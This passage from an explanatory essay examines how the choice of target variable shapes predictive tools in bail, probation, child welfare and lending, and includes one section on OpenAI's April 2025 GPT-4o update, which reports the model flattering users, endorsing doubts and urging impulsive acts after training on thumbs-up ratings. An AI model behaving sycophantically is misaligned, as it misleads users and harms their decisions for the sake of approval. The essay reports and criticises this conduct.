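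The model was a random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees. The researchers adjusted the mix of cases used to grow each tree until the model made roughly ten false alarms for every miss. They then tested it on cases they had held back.

| | Charged with murder or attempted murder within two years | Not charged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 |

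The model made about eleven false alarms for every miss, close to the ratio the officials had asked for. But making ten times as many false alarms as misses is different from treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the formula gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9 per cent, for flagging someone, whereas only 6 per cent of the people flagged went on to face a charge.

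If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, which is the officials' figure, the model's errors total 2,193 + 1,980 = 4,173. Flagging nobody would have meant 345 misses, for a total of 3,450, so it would have been better than using the model. The model is worth using only if a miss is at least fifteen times as bad as a false alarm (2,193/147), and that assumes the special unit prevents every murder it has warning of. If it prevented one in five, a miss would have to be about 75 times as bad.

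A murder is surely more than ten times as bad as some unnecessary therapy, and the officials may well have thought so too. They probably meant "ten" as a rough way of saying that they would accept a lot of false alarms. This is harmless as long as a flag brings mostly help. But Philadelphia's judges also asked for the murder forecasts to use in bail decisions, and officials have to choose the threshold again for each new use of a score. If jail is twenty times as bad for a harmless person as extra supervision, the officials' scale would make jailing a harmless person twice as bad as missing a murder, which hardly anyone believes. Berk and colleagues note that many people would find so many false alarms unacceptable as grounds for punishment or extra restraint.

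The department later extended forecasting to all new cases. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, report that "high risk" now meant a charge for murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime within two years. The department's leaders again chose a ratio of ten to one, but the resulting model put far more people in the high-risk group than officers could supervise, which was at most about 15 per cent of cases. After several attempts, the department settled on a model that made 11,700 false alarms and 4,468 misses, or about 2.6 false alarms for each miss.

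In this account, the ratio fell because there were too few officers, and there is no sign that anyone had come to see a missed robbery as less serious. The shortage also limited the choice of target. With a five-year follow-up, more than 15 per cent of cases would have been truly high risk, and the model would have had to miss more people than it wrongly flagged, which the leaders would not accept. Adding burglary and simple assault to the list of serious crimes would have caused similar trouble, so the definition of a serious crime depended partly on the number of officers.

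### Durham's cautious errors

Geoffrey Barnes, one of the Philadelphia researchers, later built a similar tool with Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, sorted newly arrested people into three groups. It forecast that those at high risk would commit a serious offence within two years, those at moderate risk a lesser offence, and those at low risk none. A moderate forecast could make a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*). Custody officers could overrule the tool.

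The force decided how to weigh the errors. In *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, a thesis that Barnes supervised, Urwin (2016) calls a forecast "cautious" if it was too high and "dangerous" if it was too low. HART made 1.94 cautious errors for each dangerous one in the data used to build it, and 2.26 when Urwin checked it against 14,882 custody records from 2013. As in Philadelphia, these figures count the errors that occurred, so they do not directly show how the force meant to weigh the two kinds.

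HART rarely made the error the force feared most. Only 2.4 per cent of the people it rated low risk were later arrested for a serious offence. But it gave a high rating to only 53 per cent of those later arrested for one, compared with 73 per cent in the data used to build it. Most of the others had a moderate rating, the rating that could keep them out of court. In about 1,500 cases, HART gave a high rating to someone whom police later arrested only for a less serious offence. If officers had followed the tool, these people could have lost their chance at Checkpoint.

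Urwin examined three of the 108 cases in which someone rated low risk was then arrested for a serious offence. Police had arrested one person for rape and another for sexual offences involving a child, and took no further action in either case. A court found the third not guilty of arson and grievous bodily harm. All three counted among HART's worst errors because the tool was built to predict arrests. Some of them may have been guilty, but the tool may also have been right about all three. Three cases, one of them hand-picked, are weak evidence about the other 105, but they make it harder to know what a published rate of "dangerous errors" means.

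Oswald, Urwin, Barnes and colleagues recommend that a police force whose tool leans towards false alarms consider how it justifies this. Durham police used HART until 2021. According to the campaign group Fair Trials, the tool profiled more than 12,000 people, and the force said it stopped using it because refining it and keeping up with ethical and legal oversight took too many resources.

### How bad is a month in jail?

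In Philadelphia and Durham, officials judged how harmful the errors were, whereas the legal scholars Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked members of the public. The US Supreme Court's position is that the state may detain a defendant when its interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty. Stevenson and Mayson interpret this to mean that detention must prevent more harm than it causes. They argue that the defendant's suffering must count in full because the law forbids punishment before trial.

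Let *D* be the harm of the detention and *C* the harm of the crime it might prevent. Detention then passes the test when

$$pC > D, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{D}{C}$$

This is the earlier formula in another form. Jailing someone who would have offended also causes harm *D*, so the net harm of a miss is *C* − *D*, while the harm of a false alarm is *D*. Putting these into *F*/(*F* + *M*) gives *D*/*C*.

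To estimate *D*/*C*, Stevenson and Mayson asked people to imagine both harms happening to themselves. Some questions asked them to choose between, for example, a month in jail and being the victim of a burglary. Others asked how much time in jail would be as bad as the crime. The method borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that fair principles are the ones people would choose without knowing their own place in society. It also avoids putting a price on either harm. How much a dollar means to someone depends on how much money they have, as the two explain in The Appeal's *Virtually No One Is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*.

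The median respondent thought that one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime. *D*/*C* is therefore 1 when a month's detention is meant to prevent one aggravated assault, and to justify the detention the county would have to be certain that the defendant would otherwise commit the assault. If the harm of jail grows in proportion to its length, a month's detention would have to prevent about thirty burglaries to be justified.

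No tool identifies a group whose risk comes close to what the median answer requires. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which even the highest risk group had only a 2.5 per cent chance of a new arrest for violence within a month. They conclude that a court would have to jail forty such people for a month to prevent one violent offence. But this treats arrests as if they were offences. If about 35 per cent of violent offences lead to an arrest, as rough figures for aggravated assault suggest, the chance of an offence would be nearer 7 per cent, and the court would have to jail about fourteen people. Even then, the risk is far below what the median answer requires.

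The spread of answers is a bigger difficulty. In a survey table reproduced by the blogger Carter, a quarter of respondents thought that an assault was no worse than five days in jail, while a tenth thought it at least as bad as three and a half years. For someone who equates an assault with three and a half years in jail, a month in jail is about a fortieth as bad as an assault, so the threshold is only about 2.4 per cent. The highest COMPAS group would just exceed it, even before any correction for unrecorded offences. A legislature that adopts the median is choosing between these people's views, and the survey data can't settle whether it should.

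Others will object to giving a defendant and a victim equal weight, because the defendant is probably guilty of something. Stevenson and Mayson reply that this is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, but they admit that the intuition is strong and in some cases seems just. They also left out burdens on everyone else, which they expect both from detention, such as the expense of running jails, and from crime, such as fear. Other researchers have found a similar dread of confinement, which is their strongest evidence that the result isn't a quirk. Bambauer and Roth (2021), for instance, used a similar survey to compare crimes with prison sentences, and report that some crimes routinely bring sentences grossly out of proportion to the harm done.

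### Blackstone's ten guilty men

The best-known weighting of false alarms against misses in criminal law dates from the 1760s, when the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/(10 + 1), or about 91 per cent. Philadelphia's officials treated a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 9 per cent.

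A county that applied Blackstone's ratio to bail would detain almost nobody, since hardly any forecast of violence reaches the 91 per cent certainty it implies. Some people would welcome that, but the ratio concerns proof of a past crime, and there are good reasons to think that prediction is different. A miss is worse when a court releases someone who then attacks a neighbour, because detention could have prevented the attack, whereas convicting a guilty person cannot undo the crime. A conviction also condemns a person, which preventive detention is not supposed to do. Governments quarantine people who may carry a dangerous disease, and few people would insist on 91 per cent certainty first.

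The comparison with quarantine has limits, however, because infected people can spread a disease without choosing to, while a defendant can decide not to offend. Jail also does much the same harm whether it is legally classed as punishment or prevention. So the objection gives a reason to raise *M*, and perhaps to lower *F* a little, but it doesn't justify treating detention as a minor harm. Blackstone's ratio is still a useful warning that a threshold of 10 or 20 per cent needs to be justified, since it allows the state to jail several harmless people for each dangerous one.

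Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that many thoughtful people believe the state may never lock up a responsible adult solely to prevent a future crime. On this view, no exchange rate between false alarms and misses is right, because a person's liberty shouldn't be traded against other people's safety. The threshold formula can't answer this objection, because it assumes that such trades are legitimate. American law allows such trades, at least before trial. On any given day, nearly 500,000 people are in the country's jails awaiting trial.

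### One threshold, two standards

Suppose a state legislature holds public hearings, decides that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and writes the corresponding threshold of 25 per cent into law. That would be more open than anything done in Philadelphia or Durham, but the law's effect would still depend on what the tool predicts.

How bad a miss is depends on what the tool predicts. The four invented defendants have scores from two models, one for the chance of any arrest within two years and one for the chance of arrest for violence before trial. If the county applies the 25 per cent threshold to the first model, it jails the shoplifter, who scores 60 per cent, and the drug user, who scores 55 per cent. If it applies the same threshold to the second, it jails nobody, because the highest score is 12 per cent. But the legislature might reasonably think that missing a violent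 crime is thirty times as bad as jailing a harmless person. The threshold for violence would then be 1/31, or about 3.2 per cent, and the county would jail the two defendants who score 9 and 12 per cent and release the shoplifter and the drug user.

Choosing a serious offence as the target helps with this problem, but not with the gap between arrests and offences. In the arrest example, the two people's police catch 60 and 40 per cent of offenders respectively and never arrest anyone innocent. If the tool predicts arrest perfectly, a person whose predicted chance of arrest is exactly at the threshold *t* has a *t*/*a* chance of offending, with *a* as before.

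| | First person (police catch 60% of offenders) | Second person (police catch 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrest at the threshold | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of offending at the threshold | 42% | 63% |
| How many times as bad as a false alarm a miss is, in effect | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The last row gives (1 − *t*)/*t*, with each person's chance of offending as *t*. The legislature set an exchange rate of three to one in the statute, but using the proxy produced two other rates. In the second person's case, the county acts as if jailing a harmless person were worse than releasing a dangerous one, even if nobody at the hearings held that view.

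In the original example, both people have a 50 per cent chance of offending, twice the level at which the legislature meant to act. But their scores are 30 and 20 per cent, so the county jails the first and releases the second. The first person can fairly complain of unequal treatment, and so can the second person's neighbours.

Wrongful arrests can widen the gap. If police also arrest 5 per cent of non-offenders in the first person's area, the chance of offending at the threshold there falls from 42 to about 36 per cent. This figure comes from the same correction used to calculate offending from arrests, (*t* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

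Moving the threshold can't fix this. If the legislature lowered it to 15 per cent, the first person would reach it at a 25 per cent chance of offending, as intended, but the second would reach it only at 37.5 per cent. When police never arrest the innocent, the second figure is one and a half times the first at any threshold, because 0.6 is one and a half times 0.4.

The county could get what the legislature wanted by using two thresholds, 15 per cent for people like the first person and 10 per cent for people like the second. To do so, it would need to know how often police catch offenders in each place. It would also have to explain to a defendant with a score of 12 per cent why he is in jail when someone from another neighbourhood with a score of 14 per cent has been released.

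## Aims that the target leaves out

If a county knew exactly how often police catch offenders in each neighbourhood, it could correct its scores and apply its threshold as the legislature intended. But its tool would still predict only one outcome, and the people who use such tools usually have several aims. A sentencing judge has to punish fairly as well as prevent crime, and a child welfare agency needs to know what its help would change.

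### The other purposes of a sentence

*“Fair” Risk Assessments* (Green, 2018) lists four aims of sentencing: to keep offenders from committing more crimes (incapacitation), to deter other people, to rehabilitate, and to deliver just punishment. Only incapacitation has a measure that suits machine learning, namely recidivism. Green argues that a judge who sees a recidivism score may therefore give incapacitation more weight. That would change sentencing policy, probably without formal review or public debate.

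Better records would solve only part of this problem. A state could partly measure rehabilitation by checking whether people have a job or have stayed off drugs two years after release. Deterrence is harder to measure because it works on other people, most of whom never appear in the defendant's file. Just punishment depends on what the defendant has already done, so there is no future outcome to predict. No target variable attached to a defendant's case could capture either of these last two aims.

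Suppose a 19-year-old has stolen three phones and a 60-year-old with no record has killed his wife. Any sensible recidivism model would give the 19-year-old the higher score, but a judge would still give the 60-year-old the longer sentence because his offence is far more serious. In less extreme cases, the danger is that a judge gives the risk score too much weight because it is precise and the judge has only a vague sense of what the offence deserves.

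Some evidence suggests that scores can change how judges weigh these aims. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, and some also saw an estimate of how likely the defendant was to reoffend. The estimate raised the probability of jail or prison from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent for relatively poor defendants and lowered it from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent for affluent ones. Perhaps judges who did not see the estimate treated poverty as a reason for leniency, which is a consideration about just punishment, while those who saw it treated poverty as a sign of risk. This fits Green's argument, but other explanations are possible, and judges may behave differently with real defendants.

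A tool's target doesn't always displace other aims, because officials can disregard a score when they care about something else. Green reports that some New Jersey defendants accused of gun offences committed further crimes after courts released them before trial. The state attorney general's office then pressed the courts to detain everyone facing those charges, whatever their risk score.

### Missed court dates in New York

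A model can look better than a judge simply because it leaves out some of the judge's aims. Suppose a judge jails a man who would certainly come to court but might attack a witness first. Anyone who counts only missed court dates will consider this a mistake and think that a model that recommends releasing him has corrected it. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, call this omitted-payoff bias.

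Let Δ₁ be the reduction in missed court dates when a model replaces the judges, and Δ₂ the reduction in violent crime. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights that society puts on the two outcomes, then

$$\text{total gain} = w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2$$

A study that reports only Δ₁ exaggerates the gain if Δ₂ is negative. If violence is bad enough, the total could be negative even when the model greatly reduces missed court dates.

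Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to test a model that predicted missed court dates. They chose that target because New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. In their simulation, using the model's predictions to decide whom to jail could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in missed court dates. These are estimates, since nobody knows how the people whom judges jailed would have behaved if released.

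The researchers then compared the model with the judges on outcomes it had not been trained to predict. The model did better on all those they examined, including violent crime, partly because the outcomes tend to occur together. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the model rated most likely to miss court. The table compares those people with all the defendants whom judges released.

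| Outcome | Riskiest 1 per cent, if released | All released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date | about 56% | about 15% |
| Arrested for a new crime | about 63% | about 26% |
| Arrested for murder, rape or robbery | about 5% | about 2% |

This is the best evidence that the choice of target sometimes matters less than critics think. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both positive, the total gain is positive whatever the weights, so New Yorkers could agree that the model was an improvement without agreeing on how many missed hearings are as bad as one assault. Defendants like the four invented ones, whose order reversed when the target changed from any arrest to violent arrest, could exist, but New York's real defendants seem to have ranked more similarly on different risks.

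The result is limited because it compares the model with judges, who made enough mistakes that a model could improve on them in several ways at once. Two models with different targets could both beat the judges and still jail different people, so the city would have to choose between them. The crime figures also come from arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime.

A test of this kind also cannot cover aims that nobody recorded. Kleinberg and colleagues did consider racial disparities, and found that the model could reduce them while keeping its other gains. But a judge may release a mother because her children would otherwise go into care, and the simulation would count her release as an error if she then missed a hearing. The simulation also measures the burden of detention by the number of people in jail, as if a month there did the same harm to everyone.

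### Children whom help protects

Records show what happened to people after someone decided how to treat them, but an agency making such a decision often needs to know what would happen if it did nothing.

Child welfare agencies in the United States receive more than four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect. For each call, a worker either "screens in" the case, opening an investigation that may lead to services for the family, or screens it out. In Allegheny County, 25 per cent of cases led to another call within six months. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) gives estimates of 30 per cent if the county had screened out every case and 20 per cent if it had screened in every case.

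Let *r*₀ be the chance of another call if workers screen a case out, *r*₁ the chance if they screen it in, and *s* the share of similar cases that they screen in. If workers choose among similar cases more or less at random, then

$$\text{recorded rate} = (1-s)\,r_0 + s\,r_1 = r_0 - s\,(r_0 - r_1)$$

Allegheny County screened in about half its cases. If the risk without help is 0.30 and screening a family in lowers it by 0.10, the recorded rate is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25. The recorded rate understates the risk without help by the share of families screened in, multiplied by the reduction in their risk. The understatement is therefore largest for the families whom workers help most often and who benefit most.

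| | Risk if screened out | Risk if screened in | Share screened in | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families whom help protects | 40% | 10% | 90% | 13% |
| Families whom help doesn't affect | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% |

A model trained on these records would rate families of the first kind as safer, although without help they are twice as likely to be the subject of another call. If the agency followed the scores, it would withdraw help from the families who needed it most. Their recorded rate would then rise towards 40 per cent and the next model might correct the mistake, but only after some children had come to harm.

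In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) studied this problem using more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline. They trained one model on all the cases and another only on cases that workers had screened out, so the second model estimates *r*₀, the risk without help.

An ordinary test on held-out cases would favour the wrong model, because the held-out outcomes also reflect the help that families received. Coston and colleagues therefore estimated what would have happened in every case without an investigation. In a simple version, the average is

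$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{r}_0(x_i) + \frac{1-T_i}{1-\hat{s}(x_i)}\bigl(Y_i - \hat{r}_0(x_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Here *T* is 1 if workers screened the case in and 0 if they didn't, *Y* is 1 if there was another call, and the hats mark estimates. The first term is the predicted risk without help. The second corrects that prediction using the errors in screened-out cases, and gives more weight to cases that resemble the ones workers usually screen in. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it works if either the predictions of risk or the estimates of who gets screened in are right.

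The model trained on all cases looked better than the one trained on screened-out cases under the ordinary test, but it did worse under the doubly robust test, where it underestimated risk for both Black and White families.

The researchers also looked at children whom social workers later removed from their homes, presumably some of the most serious cases. If the county had used the model trained on all cases to screen in the same share of calls as before, it would have screened in just over half of these children. With the other model, it would have screened in 73 per cent. This check assumes that social workers generally removed the right children, which critics of the child welfare system might dispute. But it does not rely on the same statistical method, and it supports the same model.

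Training on screened-out cases works only if the county's records contain everything that influenced both the worker's decision and the child's risk. Suppose a worker screens in a case because the caller sounded terrified, and nobody writes that down. The cases left for training will then be safer than their records suggest, and the model will still underestimate the risk. Nobody can tell from the records how often this happens. Coston and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume the records are complete enough in Allegheny County, where the data include over a thousand facts about each call.

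### A perfect label for the wrong question

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses the term "target specification bias" for a mismatch between the target as decision-makers understand it and the target as the labels define it. Doctors usually want to know what would happen to a patient under a particular treatment, whereas the labels record what happened under whatever treatment the patient got. This mismatch would remain even if the records were flawless.

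Tal's main example is a project from the 1990s to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The computer scientist Rich Caruana trained a neural network that predicted deaths well, but another program trained on the same data learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors told the researchers that this was probably because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. The death counts were correct and the rule was true of the hospitals' past patients, but a hospital that followed it would have sent asthmatic patients home.

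Tal argues that doctors wanted to know the risk of death if every patient received the same quality of care. That seems right, but someone still has to specify which care. The risks with no treatment, with antibiotics at home and in an ordinary ward are three different targets that may rank patients differently, and doctors may need all three.

The county's bail court faces a similar choice. In New York, text reminders reduced missed court dates by about a fifth among people with minor summonses. If they worked as well in the county, a defendant with a 20 per cent chance of missing court without a reminder would have about a 16 per cent chance with one. If the county uses the risk without a reminder to decide whom to jail, it will jail some people for a risk it could have reduced with a text message.

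An agency that knows each person's risk with and without help must still decide whether to give priority to the people at greatest risk or to those it can help most. Suppose a visit would lower one child's risk of serious harm from 50 to 45 per cent and another's from 30 to 10 per cent. If the agency has time for only one visit, it will prevent more harm on average by visiting the second child, but the child in greater danger will get no help. Coston and colleagues note that the standard practice in child welfare is to look for the riskiest cases, because the system has a duty to respond to any child in danger. The agency would have to decide whether to keep that rule even if it could estimate all four risks perfectly.

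### When people like bad advice

Companies that make chatbots want them to be useful, but whether users like an answer is much easier to record than whether it helped them. After a language model has learned from a large amount of text, its developer usually trains it further by having it write answers, rating them with one or more reward signals, and making highly rated answers more likely. A reward signal therefore works much like a target variable, since the model gets better at whatever the signal measures.

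In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to the early explanation in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't publish figures showing how much the ratings contributed, and said that the model's memory of past conversations may sometimes have made the sycophancy worse.

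Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were reasonable to try. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI points out, and users can often judge whether a recipe was clear or code ran. They are less able to notice when an answer has encouraged them to quit a job or stop speaking to a relative for bad reasons. Approval is therefore a poor measure of benefit in the conversations where bad advice can do the most harm.

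Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. They were almost bound to, because such trials measure things like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and which of two answers people prefer, and the company had trained the model partly on those ratings. The test therefore had the same weakness as the training signal, much as held-out arrest labels contain the same errors as the labels used for training. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users. It later called this "the wrong call" and said that in future it would test for sycophancy and would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if users liked it.

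Later research suggests that the problem goes beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who got sycophantic answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. The experiments measured stated intentions, not what happened to the relationships, but they show that people preferred answers that were probably worse for them.

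OpenAI made a general decision about how to treat a very large number of people, though it wasn't public policy in the sense that a bail tool is, because no court or agency was involved. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and concedes that a single default personality can't suit all of them.

### Is any target good enough?

Some critics would say that the search for a better target is a mistake. Chelsea Barabas and colleagues, in *Interventions over Predictions* (2018), argue that the debate about risk assessment should focus more on its purpose than on its accuracy or bias. They would use machine learning to help diagnose what drives crime and find out what reduces it, instead of forecasting which individuals will offend. A county that took this advice would try to learn why defendants miss court, then test whether reminders,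 bus fares or child care helped.

Studying what drives crime and testing measures such as bus fares would probably do more good than another risk score, and errors in this work would not put anyone in jail. But it still requires choosing a target. To find out whether bus fares work, the county has to define success, which could mean fewer missed hearings, fewer arrests or fewer people losing their jobs. A study of what drives crime would also give little help to a judge who has to decide that afternoon whether to release a particular defendant.

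Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make a broader case. They use "predictive optimization" for any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then makes decisions about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and other documents, found 47 likely examples, and chose eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS, Allegheny County's child welfare tool and a health care product from Optum. They then assessed each one against seven objections:

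- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The target may not match the construct.
- The people in the training data may differ from the people the tool is used on.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
- Differences in performance between groups can't be fully fixed by adjusting the model.
- People often can't challenge the result effectively.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

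Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. They say it is now usually up to outsiders to prove that a system does harm. They conclude that such systems should instead be presumed illegitimate until their developers justify them, and they supply 27 questions for developers to answer.

Some economists, including Kleinberg, had argued that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the rain, so all you need is a forecast. Wang and colleagues found no such problem among the cases they examined. The resemblance is weaker for bail when the court can also offer reminders, or cares about what jail does to people afterwards. Otherwise bail might come close, because a person in jail can't skip a hearing, so the court mainly needs to know what would happen on release.

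Even a sensible target can leave something out, as an invented example in the same paper shows. The state of West Dakota stops using a minimum driving age and instead gives licences to teenagers with a low predicted risk of an accident. It expects 15 per cent fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10 per cent more teenagers with licences. But families can no longer tell when a child will be able to drive, so they can't plan when to buy a car or whether to move somewhere without a school bus. A fixed age is a crude guide to safety, but everyone knows in advance what it requires. This predictability is a benefit of the rule as a whole, so it would not appear in any individual driver's record and no label could include it.

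Some of the evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Wang and colleagues looked for consequential systems with enough documentation to criticise, so the eight cases are not a random sample. For Velogica, a tool that assesses life insurance applicants, the evidence on all seven points is partial or circumstantial. Wang and colleagues also assess systems against their developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a developer who claimed only that a system did somewhat better than the average judge would have much less to prove.

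The best reply relies on that more modest claim. Most of the seven objections apply to judges too. In New York, a model with a single target would apparently have done better than judges on several outcomes at once. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study of another American city by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, in which only a small fraction of judges outperformed the algorithm. If the county bans its tool, judges roughly like these will make the decisions instead.

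This reply is convincing against anyone who thinks removing a tool is enough. It is weaker against Wang and colleagues, who admit that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm. They also suggest alternatives other than a judge's intuition, such as a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard when places are scarce, as in college admissions. They accept that a lottery may not suit bail, where people in the same position have a strong claim to the same treatment.

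Their other main suggestion, a return to published categories, would work better for a bail court. For instance, a legislature could require release for most misdemeanours and allow detention hearings only for listed violent offences. This rule would be cruder than a risk score and would release some dangerous people. Organised groups might also lobby for the categories they prefer. But legislators could write the rule with several aims in mind, including fair punishment and predictability, without first finding data to measure each one.

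## Who chooses the target, and who should

Teams that build predictive models usually choose the target without treating the choice as policy, unlike legislators, who know they are making policy when they list the offences that allow detention. The team needs something to predict, only some outcomes are on record, and after a few weeks of meetings one of those becomes the definition of success. An AI agent may now be the one to suggest it.

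### From good leads to credit scores

Passi and Barocas give the fullest account of a team choosing a target, based on a car-loan project they followed in 2017. The company, which they call CarCorp, sold leads to dealers. These were the details of borrowers with poor credit or short credit histories. CarCorp processed nearly two million leads that year and wanted better ones so that dealers would keep paying.

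The staff disagreed at first about what made a lead good. Some thought it was the person's salary, others whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer could finance the person, and because dealers have different approval rules, the task became matching each person to the dealers most likely to approve them.

Dealers had little reason to tell CarCorp whom they had approved, so the team turned to credit scores, which were also hard to get. American law kept CarCorp from obtaining anyone's exact score without consent. The company had rough score ranges for about a tenth of its leads, some reported by the borrowers themselves, and hoped to train a model on this group to predict everyone else's scores.

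The ranges came from several sources and overlapped. One source might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500. Business analysts suggested the threshold of 500 partly to make the data scientist's work easier, since with only two classes he no longer had to reconcile most of the ranges.

The project still failed. Too many people had credit scores between 476 and 525, on either side of the cutoff, and the models could separate them little better than chance. Free tax data by zip code didn't help. The team considered buying data from a credit bureau, but nobody could tell whether it would be useful without buying it first. One analyst later blamed the problem itself, because people can have bad credit for thousands of reasons. That explains why low credit scores are hard to tell apart, but not what makes a lead good, which was the original question.

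Each substitution was reasonable, but errors build up along a chain. Suppose each of the three steps, from quality to financeability to dealers' decisions to credit scores, gives the wrong label one time in ten, and that the errors are unrelated. Two errors cancel out, so the chance that the label is still right is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82 \text{ after two steps,}$$

$$0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.1 \approx 0.76 \text{ after three.}$$

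About a quarter of the final labels would be wrong about quality, although no single step looked bad.

Nobody in this account set out to exclude people with low scores. Managers, analysts and data scientists made the decisions based on what they thought dealers wanted, and the borrowers seem to have had no say. A better manual would probably not have changed this. The first step in CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted guide to running such projects, is to convert the business goal into a data-mining problem, but Passi and Barocas found the guide very vague about how to do so.

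### Accuracy has a number and relevance doesn't

Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, who tried to satisfy five criteria when they built a target. They wanted it to be valid, simple, predictable, portable to other settings and affordable. Only validity concerns whether the target captures the construct, so a target could do well on the other four criteria and capture almost none of it.

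In measurement textbooks, a researcher first defines a concept such as proficiency in mathematics, then designs a test for it and collects the scores. The interviewees instead started with the data they had and rearranged them until something seemed good enough. Guerdan and colleagues call this "bricolage", a term they take from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, and are fairly sympathetic to it. The interviewees often admitted that their targets were imperfect, sometimes combined several outcomes to get a fuller picture, and sometimes gave up on a project when nothing worked. Advice that assumes people can collect new data is of little use to them.

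A shortage of data is a fair defence of a poor label when a school with a small budget uses a model to assign extra tutoring. The defence is much weaker for a court, because the shortage explains why a county chose the label but gives a person the county jails no reason to accept the result.

Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, separate the two parts of the work with a little notation. Let *U* be the recorded outcomes and *X* the features. Someone picks a rule *g* that turns the recorded outcomes into a target, and the computer then finds a model *f* that predicts it:

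$$Y = g(U), \qquad f(X) \approx Y$$

The computer can test *f* by comparing its outputs with *Y*, but it can't test *g* because the construct isn't in the data. So software that trains a model for every candidate target can measure how predictable each one is, while a person has to judge how relevant it is.

Guo and colleagues tested how such software affects that judgement in an experiment with 48 people. Their system ranked targets by relevance, ranked them by predictability, or picked out those that no other candidate beat on both counts. Quick feedback helped people explore more efficiently, but it also tended to draw them towards targets that models predicted well, even when these fitted the goal poorly. This happened both when the system put predictable targets first and when people explored without recommendations. Showing an estimate of relevance reduced the problem.

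Suppose a county's system rates three targets for accuracy and, on a scale of one to five, for relevance to danger. Any arrest scores 0.74 for accuracy and 3 for relevance, arrest for violence scores 0.68 and 4, and any arrest or missed court date scores 0.70 and 2. The county can drop any arrest or missed court date, because any arrest scores higher on both measures. To choose between the other two, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more relevance. Someone also had to supply the relevance ratings, and a person who thinks drug dealing is dangerous would have rated the targets differently.

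Giving up some relevance can be right if it makes the predictions more reliable. Doctors would like twelve hours' warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but a model may be reliable only three or six hours ahead. A shorter warning they can trust may help patients more. The doctors know what they are giving up, but the staff at CarCorp mostly did not.

### When a language model writes the model

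Analysts increasingly ask large language models to write this kind of code. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would estimate the right quantity when asked to build a tool for child welfare, health care or job training. As in Allegheny County, past help had changed the recorded outcomes, so the right quantity was the outcome people would have had without help.

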